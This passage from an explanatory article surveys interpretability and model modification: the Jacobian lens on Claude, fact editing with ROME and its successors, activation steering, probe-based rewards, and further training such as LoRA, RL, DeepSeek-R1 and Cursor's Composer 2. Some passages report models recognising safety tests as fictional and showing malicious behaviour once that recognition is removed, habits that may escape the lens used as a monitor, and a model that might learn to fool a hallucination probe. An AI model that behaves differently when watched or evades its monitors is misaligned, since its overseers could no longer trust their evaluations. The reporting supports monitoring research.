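W is the model's last matrix, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax is the formula that turns scores into probabilities. The top words in the readout are the ones these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J. It works well in the last layers but less well in earlier ones, which use different coordinates.

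For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout from the middle layers contained "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction in the activations for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind with randomly chosen substitutes, the swap produced the answer that matched the substitute 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readouts showed 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers.

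Lindsey and colleagues got similar results with attribution graphs, but they had to train transcoders first. The lens needs no auxiliary network, and once J is known, a readout takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

The lens can read only a small part of the activations, but that part affects the model's answers more than its size suggests. About 25 of the lens's directions are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of an unspoken concept, such as the spider, into the part that the lens can read and the remainder. Swapping only the readable part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they kept that swap from changing the readable part.

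Another experiment shows what the lens can miss. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When questioned, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It evidently also represented the language in some other form, which the swap didn't change.

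This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the lens to watch for bad behaviour. The researchers warn that if training reinforces a harmful habit enough, the habit may operate without showing up in the readout, as the Spanish continuation did. They say they aren't comfortable claiming the method is sufficient for monitoring.

Interpretability tools can still reveal problems that a good score on ordinary tests would not. In some safety evaluations, the lens's readout contained "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognized the situation as a test. Removing those representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. The lens also found "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, but the researchers already knew about that fault. Amodei describes an exercise in which several teams had to find a flaw that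 another team had planted in a model. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

The lens has other limits. It can name only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It lists words without showing how they relate. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and nearly all are unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change.

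The "global workspace" of the title comes from a neuroscience theory that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) based their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, on several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and the study changed partly in response to their questions. That is more outside scrutiny than most company research gets before publication, but people outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiments on Claude without its weights.

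### Could a theory fill the gap?

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a mathematical theory of how networks learn is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. In their view the main obstacle is complexity, since nothing about training is hidden from the person who runs it. That person knows the rule that updates the weights and can record every weight, activation and loss. Networks with different designs also often develop similar internal representations, which suggests that a simple common explanation might exist. (They also cite a 2026 result that this similarity depends a good deal on how one measures it.)

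The best practical example concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The best value usually changes with the width of the model, and finding it by trial is expensive for a large one. A method called μP, which came out of work on infinitely wide networks, writes the rate as

η = η₀ × width^c,

with a theoretical value for c. The developer then only has to find η₀ on a small model. If c is −1 and a rate of 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the rate at a width of 4,096 should be 0.01 ÷ 16 = 0.000625. With the same number of layers, the small model has roughly 256 times fewer weights, so each trial is far cheaper.

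There are good reasons to doubt that deep learning theory will advance much soon. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an online essay, traces much of the pessimism to work by Zhang and colleagues in 2016. Older theories had explained a network's success on new data by limits on what it can fit. Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image classifiers can memorize pictures with random labels, yet still do well on new pictures when trained on real labels. Simon and colleagues reply that the successes of deep learning are recent, that experiments are now quick and cheap, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop.

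That is a fair answer to the charge that theorists have had enough time, but it does less to show that the theory will be useful. The paper concedes that theory is little used in everyday practice. Even μP is based on a result about very wide networks, which doesn't fully explain why μP works at realistic widths. Engineers could probably have found a similar rule by experiment.

Even if learning mechanics succeeds, it will mostly improve developers' understanding of scale. It is meant to predict averages, such as the loss of a model of a given size, and a developer who could predict loss perfectly might still release a model that flatters its users. It leaves the meaning of individual mechanisms to interpretability, but it could help there too, for instance by providing a precise definition of a feature, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem.

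### The developer and an outsider with the same weights

An outsider can use the same tools as the developer on an open-weight model. The Jacobian lens requires ordinary text but not the original training data. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

The cost is modest as well. A simple way to calculate J is to work backwards once from each number in the final list. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, this takes 4,096 backward passes per prompt. Each costs about 2N FLOP per token, because there is no need to calculate changes to the weights. With 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, the total is

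2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 128 × 4,096 × 1,000 ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or a little over two hours on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Developers are better placed than outsiders to find out where a behaviour came from. If a model flatters users, for example, its developer can search the training data and reward scores for examples that would have encouraged flattery, while an outsider without the data can only guess at them. But finding such examples doesn't show how the model uses what it learned from them when it answers a new question.

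If a behaviour is absent from one intermediate checkpoint and present in the next, the developer can concentrate on the training in between. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished Claude model with its base model, and found that post-training had made reactions suited to an assistant, such as concern about safety, appear in the lens while the model was still reading a user's message. Outsiders can make the same comparison when a developer publishes both versions, but they usually can't tell which stage of post-training made the difference.

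Repeating the training with one thing changed gives the strongest evidence about what causes a model's behavior, and only someone with the training recipe can do it properly. Even a developer can't do this often for a whole large model, because each repetition of pretraining takes another 6ND floating-point operations. The developer can instead repeat part of the post-training or use smaller models, though small models may behave differently.

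An outsider who suspected that a developer had rewarded a model for user approval could fine-tune the published base model with such a reward and see whether it began to flatter users. They would also need a comparison run without that reward, because further training can itself have unexpected effects. If only the first model flattered users, the outsider would know that such a reward can cause flattery, but not that the developer had used one.

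## Changing a model by editing its weights directly

Someone who has traced a model's wrong answer to a few of its components might hope to correct it by editing the weights of those components, without further training. Researchers have tried this mostly with facts, which are easy to state and check.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for the activations that the model needs to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They ran the model normally and stored its activations, then ran it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually makes the answer wrong. In further noisy runs, they restored some of the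 stored activations and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations after layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward parts contributed far more at this position than the attention parts. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model processes the end of its name.

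### Rewriting one fact

The feed-forward part of a layer ends with a matrix, W, which ROME treats as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of activations that enters W when the model processes a name, and the value Wk is the list that comes out. To make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris, an editor must change W so that it returns a new value v* for the Space Needle's key k*, while the values for other keys change as little as possible.

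ROME obtains k* by running the model on the name after various short random texts and averaging the activations. To obtain v*, it searches for an output that would make the model say "Paris" without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". The search uses gradients, as training does, but it doesn't change any weights. The edit itself is then a single calculation:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

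The numerator of Λ is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value W gives now. C summarizes the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text and shifts the edit away from directions that are common in ordinary text.

Suppose that keys have only two numbers, that the first is typically twice as large as the second, and that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k* = (1, 1), then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), and the value for any key (k₁, k₂) moves by

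0.2k₁ + 0.8k₂

times the gap. For the Space Needle this is 1, so its value moves all the way to v*. For another subject with the key (2, 0) it is 0.4. Without C the formula would be 0.5k₁ + 0.5k₂, and the other subject's value would shift by the entire gap too.

In GPT-2 XL, W has about 10.2 million weights. The edit can change all of them, but it takes only 8,000 numbers to specify, because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

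A successful edit has to change the model's answer to the original prompt and to paraphrases of it, without changing its answers about similar subjects. Meng and colleagues tested edits that inserted false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine.

| GPT-2 XL | New fact | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| After fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
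| After ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After the Curie edit, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, didn't change. The scoring was lenient, though, because an edit counted as successful if the false answer became more probable than the true one, even if the model would have written something else. ROME also works in only one direction, so changing what the model writes about the Space Needle doesn't change what it gives as Seattle's iconic landmark.

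### Does it help to know where the fact is?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. They located each fact with the same noise method, then applied ROME at different layers. The layer edited explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding each fact's location raised this to 94.8 per cent.

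The average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain in most layers. But these high scores are a problem for the original argument. If an editor had to rewrite a fact where the model stores it, edits elsewhere should have failed. They probably work because each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong new value from one layer can outweigh the old fact from another. A successful edit therefore doesn't necessarily show that anyone has found the original mechanism.

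### Facts that should change together

If Britain gets a new prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" usually changes. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited models get such consequences right, using questions that require two to four facts. GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of them correctly before editing. After ROME changed one or more of the facts behind each question, the model gave the new correct answer to only 7.4 per cent. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, edits many facts at once across several layers. After its edits, the model recalled 96.2 per cent of the new facts but answered only 7.0 per cent of the questions correctly.

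One test case edits the model so that James Watt is the creator of the film *WALL-E* and the University of Glasgow, his employer, is in Beijing. The question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. It doesn't contain the words "University of Glasgow", from which ROME computed the key, and this is probably part of why the edit has so little effect. Prompting the model to write out its intermediate steps puts the name into the text. This raised ROME's score to 19.9 per cent, still only half the unedited model's score on the original facts.

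*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found similar inconsistencies with other kinds of related facts. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still reports a large gap between results on tests of the edited fact and results on tests of what follows from it.

### Realistic tests and long sequences of edits

The usual tests overstate how well editing works, even on the edited fact. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct Llama 2 7B's wrong answers to questions. On average, the edited model got 38.5 per cent right, compared with about 96 per cent on the usual tests. Those tests feed the model the correct answer token by token as it writes, and cut off its output at the length of the correct answer.

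Cutting off a model's output early hides many editing failures. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, ROME's score fell from 95.4 to 47.8 per cent when the output ran to its natural end. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, but its answer was still defective because it kept repeating his name.

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits one after another. By the end, models edited with ROME correctly answered only 0.1 per cent of the edited questions and almost no unrelated questions. A restricted form of fine-tuning did best, averaging 40.5 per cent on the edited questions, but it also ruined most unrelated answers. A thousand edits is few compared with the more than 500,000 question–answer pairs that Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, drew from real changes to Wikidata,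 a public database of facts.

Newer methods hold up better. AlphaEdit changes the weights only in directions that should hardly affect the facts the editor wants to keep. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared AlphaEdit with ROME and SCR. SCR leaves the weights alone, looks up the new fact in a collection of texts and adds it to the prompt. These are their results for a sequence of edits to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek.

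| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

Editing with AlphaEdit cut the model's score on unrelated facts by about half, from 15.5 to 8.0. SCR is clearly better in every column, but each query takes longer because the program has to search for the fact and the model has to read it. Weight edits can also fail in another way in reasoning models, which may produce the new answer at first and then return to the old fact as they reason.

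After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, the model's accuracy on mathematical problems was almost unchanged, whereas after 100 edits with ROME it was close to zero. The researchers conclude that weight editing methods "consistently damage core LLM capabilities", which is too sweeping for AlphaEdit.

They explain the damage by the fact that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Their measure divides the size of the change in a direction by the typical size of the activations in that direction. A change of 0.01 is negligible where the typical size is 10, but ten times the normal signal where it is 0.001. This explanation may be right, although a direction that hardly varies may also hardly matter to the output. The measure closely tracked the decline in ROME's performance, but both increase as edits accumulate, so the correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other. For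 AlphaEdit, the relation was not significant.

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) argues that earlier comparisons used poor implementations of fine-tuning. Its version, which trains only a selected part of the model, reportedly beats the specialized editing methods and handles 100,000 edits and models of up to 72 billion parameters. If so, the best way to put many facts into the weights is carefully restricted fine-tuning.

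### Steering the activations

Steering changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights as they are. At a chosen layer, the program replaces the activations h with

h + αw,

where w is a direction that stands for some concept and α sets the strength. A simple way to get w is to average the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtract the average on texts that don't. The direction can also be that of a sparse autoencoder feature.

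*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with fine-tuning and with asking for the concept in the prompt. The tests used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. A language model gave each answer separate grades from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so a fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the question gets zero.

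| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes a small change to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a small set of added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns a steering direction by training) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting worked much better in the larger model, but the steering methods didn't improve. Steering also involved a trade-off, because stronger steering made the models worse at following the instruction.

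Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering, with an average steering score of 0.10. A direction that reliably indicates a concept can therefore be a poor choice for steering the model. Hase and colleagues had found something similar with facts.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders scored low partly because their features were poorly labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and label the features, and got close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. This is an improvement, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original results. The original tests also covered only two fairly small models, so they are weak evidence about steering in the largest ones.

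### Using interpretability to guide training

Developers can also let training change the weights and use interpretability to control what the model learns, which the company Goodfire calls intentional design. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's arithmetic and make it talk like a pirate all the time.

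To predict what a model would learn from a text, Goodfire calculates the gradient, the direction in which training on the text would push the activations. It then measures how far the gradient points along each autoencoder feature's direction and weights the result by how active the feature is. The resulting list includes features for mathematics and pirate speech, along with incidental ones, such as a feature for sentences that begin with "So". A developer could then keep the mathematics and reject the rest.

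Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model still learns the same thing from the data but represents it another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem. It also acknowledges that a developer could solve the pirate example by ordinary means, such as generating solutions in plain English. The approach would be more valuable where nobody had noticed the unwanted pattern in the data.

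Interpretability can also supply the reward. Goodfire trained a probe to detect hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, and rewarded a model for answers in which the probe detected none. The model could learn to change its activations to evade the probe, so Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which processes the answers but isn't trained. The model being trained can then affect its reward only through what it writes, though it might still learn to make false statements that the probe misses. Goodfire reports that the method works well over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe can still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

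Goodfire published a paper on this method, *Features as Rewards*, in February 2026. In June it published *Predictive Data Debugging*, on finding out what a dataset will teach a model before training on it. Interpretability is Goodfire's business, so its reports of success need outside confirmation. The most useful test would compare this method with conventional training that uses the same data and compute, and measure hallucinations without the probe that supplied the reward.

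Goodfire says its current techniques mostly shape relatively simple behaviours. Amodei hopes to use interpretability to check finished models for problems, but that check is less independent if the developer has already used the same tools to train the model. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing.

### Corrections and general ability

Direct editing suits corrections because the editor already knows what the model should do instead. ROME can't calculate v* until someone supplies the answer "Paris", and a steering direction usually requires examples of the concept. Even a thousand successful edits would only add facts the editor already knew.

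Making a model better at mathematics is a different problem, because nobody can write down the right output for every question it might be given, and there is no single key whose value an editor could replace. The best result for general ability in these experiments is that AlphaEdit did little harm. Ren and colleagues saw slight gains on some mathematics datasets, but the edits concerned unrelated facts, so there is no reason to think they taught the model any mathematics.

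A reward from a probe is less limited, because the probe can score answers that nobody wrote in advance. But using this reward means training the model further, since the model has to produce those answers and learn from the scores.

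## Improving a model by training it further

Nobody needs to know how a model works to improve it by further training. Gradient descent, the method that set the weights in the first place, uses only the current weights and a measure of the model's error. If θ stands for all the weights and L for the error, each step replaces θ with

θ − η∇L(θ).

The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how quickly the error would rise if each weight were increased slightly, and η is the learning rate. If a weight is 0.5, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. The calculation is the same whatever the weight does in the model.

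Further training often improves a model's answers even to questions that the training data didn't contain. But each training step makes whatever changes lower the error, including changes nobody intended.

Further training can also take surprisingly little data, because a finished model already has much of what it needs for a new skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small chess models that read replies to check but never had their predictions of those replies corrected. When they turned the correction on, the most advanced models reached a set level of skill with under 1 per cent of the tokens that a new model needed (3.1 to 7.5 per cent, counting some steps that first rebuilt the optimizer's state). As a control, they taught the same models a scrambled rule that new models learned just as quickly as the real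 one. The already trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so they must already have known much about the real one.

### The methods in order of cost

The cheapest common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It freezes a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns and adds the product of two thin matrices:

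W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, A and B together contain 131,072 weights, or 0.8 per cent of the 16.8 million in W. Adapting four such matrices in each of 32 layers adds about 16.8 million weights, or 0.24 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model.

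LoRA mainly saves memory. A common way of training uses about 16 bytes for every weight that changes, because it stores the gradient and the optimizer's records along with the weight. For 7 billion weights, that is 112 GB. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 14 GB, and the matrices A and B, with their gradients and optimizer records, take about 0.3 GB. Both methods also need memory for activations. LoRA saves less computation, because the error must still be backpropagated through the whole model. For a model with N weights, LoRA takes about 4N FLOP per token, compared with 6N for full fine-tuning, which changes every weight.

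LoRA works well for small changes of style, format or task, but full fine-tuning generally learns more from larger amounts of new material. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues compared the two on programming and mathematics. They found that LoRA generally learned less than full fine-tuning but forgot less of what the model could already do.

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes the better-than-average ones more likely, so it needs no example answers. For example, a model might attempt a programming task four times, scoring 1 for the attempt that passes the tests and 0 for the three that fail. The average is 0.25, so the success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all four attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. The method therefore suits tasks that the model can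 already do occasionally and that a program can check.

Continued pretraining, often on billions of tokens, is the usual way to teach a model a new language or field. Developers normally lower the learning rate almost to zero by the end of pretraining, so whoever continues the training has to raise it again, or the model will hardly learn from the new text. If they raise it too far, the model loses old abilities. Mixing in some of the old data, known as replay, reduces this forgetting. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues reported in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) that raising the rate, lowering it again and replaying old data could match retraining on all the data, in models of up to 10 billion parameters.

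These are rough times for a 7-billion-parameter model on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Method | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 10 million tokens | 5 minutes |
| Full fine-tuning | 10 million tokens | 7 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning | 160,000 answers of 4,000 tokens | 12 hours |
| Continued pretraining | 50 billion tokens | 24 days |
| Training from scratch | 2 trillion tokens | 972 days |

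Reinforcement learning takes longer than this in practice, because processors generate text much less efficiently than they process existing text. A developer can also spend more on reinforcement learning than on continued pretraining.

### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of cheap further training is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek started from its own V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million processor-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

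In figures published with a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that training R1 took 147,000 processor hours and cost $294,000, about 5 per cent of the cost of V3. Most of this went into R1-Zero, a first version trained by reinforcement learning alone. During that training, its score for a single attempt at AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added example answers and more rounds of training for R1.

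Neither price is the full cost of making such a model, though people often quote them that way. DeepSeek says that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data. The R1 figure excludes the cost of V3 and of preliminary experiments on a smaller model. Neither figure includes salaries. A newcomer who rented the same processors for the same number of hours would probably not reproduce R1, because they would still have to find out which settings and rewards work.

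### Cursor's Composer

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, spent far more on further training. Its model Composer 2 came out in March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorized commercial partnership, in a reply that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

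According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on data that was mostly code. To check that this was worthwhile, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it.

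The reinforcement learning used tasks and tools like those in the finished product. It rewarded correct code and penalized wasted effort, with a penalty that grows quickly at first and then more slowly:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x measures effort, such as tokens written and tools used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort add 2.0 to the penalty, while going from 96 to 99 adds only 0.3. This strongly encourages the model to finish easy jobs quickly without pushing it much to give up on hard ones. Cursor still had to watch for habits that the rewards did not account for. At one point the model began to leave long trains of thought in code comments, and Cursor says it sometimes added new rewards to deal with such problems.

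Cursor's share of Composer 2 is less clear than the press coverage suggests, because two reports describe it differently. eWeek reports that, according to Cursor's Lee Robinson, the base accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind the final model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports him as saying that the base accounted for a quarter of the pretraining alone, which would exclude reinforcement learning. If eWeek is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used on the base. For the next version, Composer 2.5, The Decoder puts Cursor's share at 85 per cent, or nearly six times the base's. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (deeplearning.ai) says that Cursor again started from the Kimi weights and followed the same recipe.

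Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a test that Cursor built from its own engineers' work, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Cursor trained Composer 2 for the same kind of work that the test covers. Composer 1.5 is Cursor's previous model, so the gain over it doesn't measure how much the further training added to Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 also scored 73.7 on the multilingual version of SWE-bench, a public programming test, and Cursor calls that score comparable to those of the best systems.

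Cursor has since started work on a model that isn't built on an open-source one. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports the new model's compute at ten to twenty times that of earlier Cursor models. At that scale, a new model may outperform one made by further training an existing model.

### Teaching a model Portuguese

Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, tried both approaches on a university budget. They trained a Portuguese model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch on about 408 billion tokens. They also continued pretraining three base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series on 50 to 100 billion tokens of Portuguese. They gave all the models an easy and a hard set of Portuguese tests, on which guessing scores near zero.

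| Starting point | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, 0.6B | 40.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, before and after | 26.4 → 39.9 | 32.4 → 30.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, before and after | 40.9 → 48.0 | 48.0 → 47.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, before and after | 52.5 → 57.4 | 63.2 → 61.0 |

The two small models are equally good at the easy tests, but the new one is close to guessing on the hard tests, such as exam questions and reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues found that these abilities begin to show only after at least 660 billion training tokens. By the 6ND formula, adapting the small Qwen model took about a tenth of the compute of training the new one. Further training was clearly the better choice here because Alibaba had already done the original training. The Portuguese text amounted to less than 0.3 per cent of the original pretraining data.

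The hard scores fell slightly in all three Qwen models. The models may have forgotten some of what they knew, since the new text was entirely Portuguese. Portuguese tests can't measure how much English they lost.

Because Corrêa and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, they also had to guess how those weights had been trained. They set the new learning rates as a fraction of what they inferred Alibaba had used, and tested candidates in trial runs of about 10 billion tokens each. The combination of optimizers they had chosen for the model trained from scratch did worse on the Qwen weights, probably because Alibaba had trained those with a different one.

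### Changing the size

A person can also make a trained model larger and then continue training it. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.8 adds 2.4 to the input of a neuron in the next layer. Two copies of that neuron, each with an outgoing weight of 0.4, add the same total. Splitting neurons this way throughout a network doubles its width without changing its outputs.

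However, identical copies receive identical updates, so they would stay identical and the extra neurons would be useless. In *μpscaling Small Models*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a little random noise to the weights so that the copies can become different. Too little noise leaves the model behaving like the small one, and too much destroys what it learned. They extend μP, the rule for adjusting the learning rate to a model's width, so that it also gives the right amount of noise. Developers can then find the learning rate and the amount of noise by enlarging a very small model many times, and use the same settings for the model they actually want to enlarge.

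In their largest test, researchers doubled the width of a GPT-2 model from 1,920 to 3,840 and counted the compute the widened model needed to reach the final loss of an equally wide model trained from scratch. The amount of compute saved depends on what else is included in the count.

| Costs included | Share of the cost of training from scratch |
|---|---|
| Training the enlarged model | 17% |
| The same, plus training the small model | 45% |
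| The same, plus the search for settings but not the small model | 69% |
| All three | 97% |

The first figure is right for someone who downloads the small model and already knows good settings. A team that had to train the small model and find the settings itself would save almost nothing. The last row somewhat understates that team's savings, because it leaves out the work of finding settings for the model trained from scratch, and because the search matters less as the real model grows.

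A more serious doubt is that the training run was short. Judging by its dimensions, the wide model has about 2 billion weights in its layers, and it trained on only 5 billion tokens. Developers now commonly use hundreds of tokens per weight, and a head start is probably worth less in a longer run. Enlarging a model can also do harm. When Ma and colleagues enlarged an image classifier, it fitted its training pictures better than a new classifier of the same size but did worse on unseen ones.

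In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025) enlarged an English model from 180 million to 572 million parameters and trained it on one of twelve languages. Their method adds noise to the weights for one copy and subtracts the same noise from the weights for the other. The noise cancels out at first, so the enlarged model starts with exactly the same outputs as the small one.

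For languages with plenty of text, such as Swedish, with 64 billion tokens, enlarging the model right before training it on the new language used compute most efficiently. For some of the languages with the least text (Northern Sámi had only 75 million tokens), this worked worse than leaving the model small. The enlarged model did better on these languages if it was first trained further on English, presumably because a small amount of text isn't enough to train so many new weights well.

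### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces. This raises the question of whether the trained model can do anything that the original could not have done with enough attempts. Researchers test this by giving both models k attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

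1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts, though, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

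In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that the trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that the training had mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already reach. One objection is that 256 attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer will include some lucky guesses. The researchers checked some of the base models' reasoning by hand and found valid solutions to difficult problems, so luck doesn't explain all of the base models' success.

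Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia got a different result by training for longer. In *ProRL* (2025), they gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on varied tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. Training helped most on the tasks the original model was worst at.

Cursor reports that both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose throughout the training of Composer 2, and interprets this as a sign that the model came to reach more correct solutions. This is evidence against a simple trade-off between the two scores. It is weaker evidence against the findings of Yue and colleagues if Cursor used only a few attempts, because they also found gains when the number of attempts was small.

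The two sets of results are compatible. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a hard problem will usually learn nothing from 16 attempts at it, because there is a 98 per cent chance that all of them fail. But if it first gets better at easier problems that use some of the same steps, its chance on the hard one may rise until it starts to succeed. This takes time, so it is more likely to happen in a long run on tasks of graded difficulty than in a short run on a narrow set. For somebody who only wants a more useful model, the dispute matters less than it may seem, because an answer that appears once in 50 attempts is worth little without a way to recognize it.

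### What further training can damage

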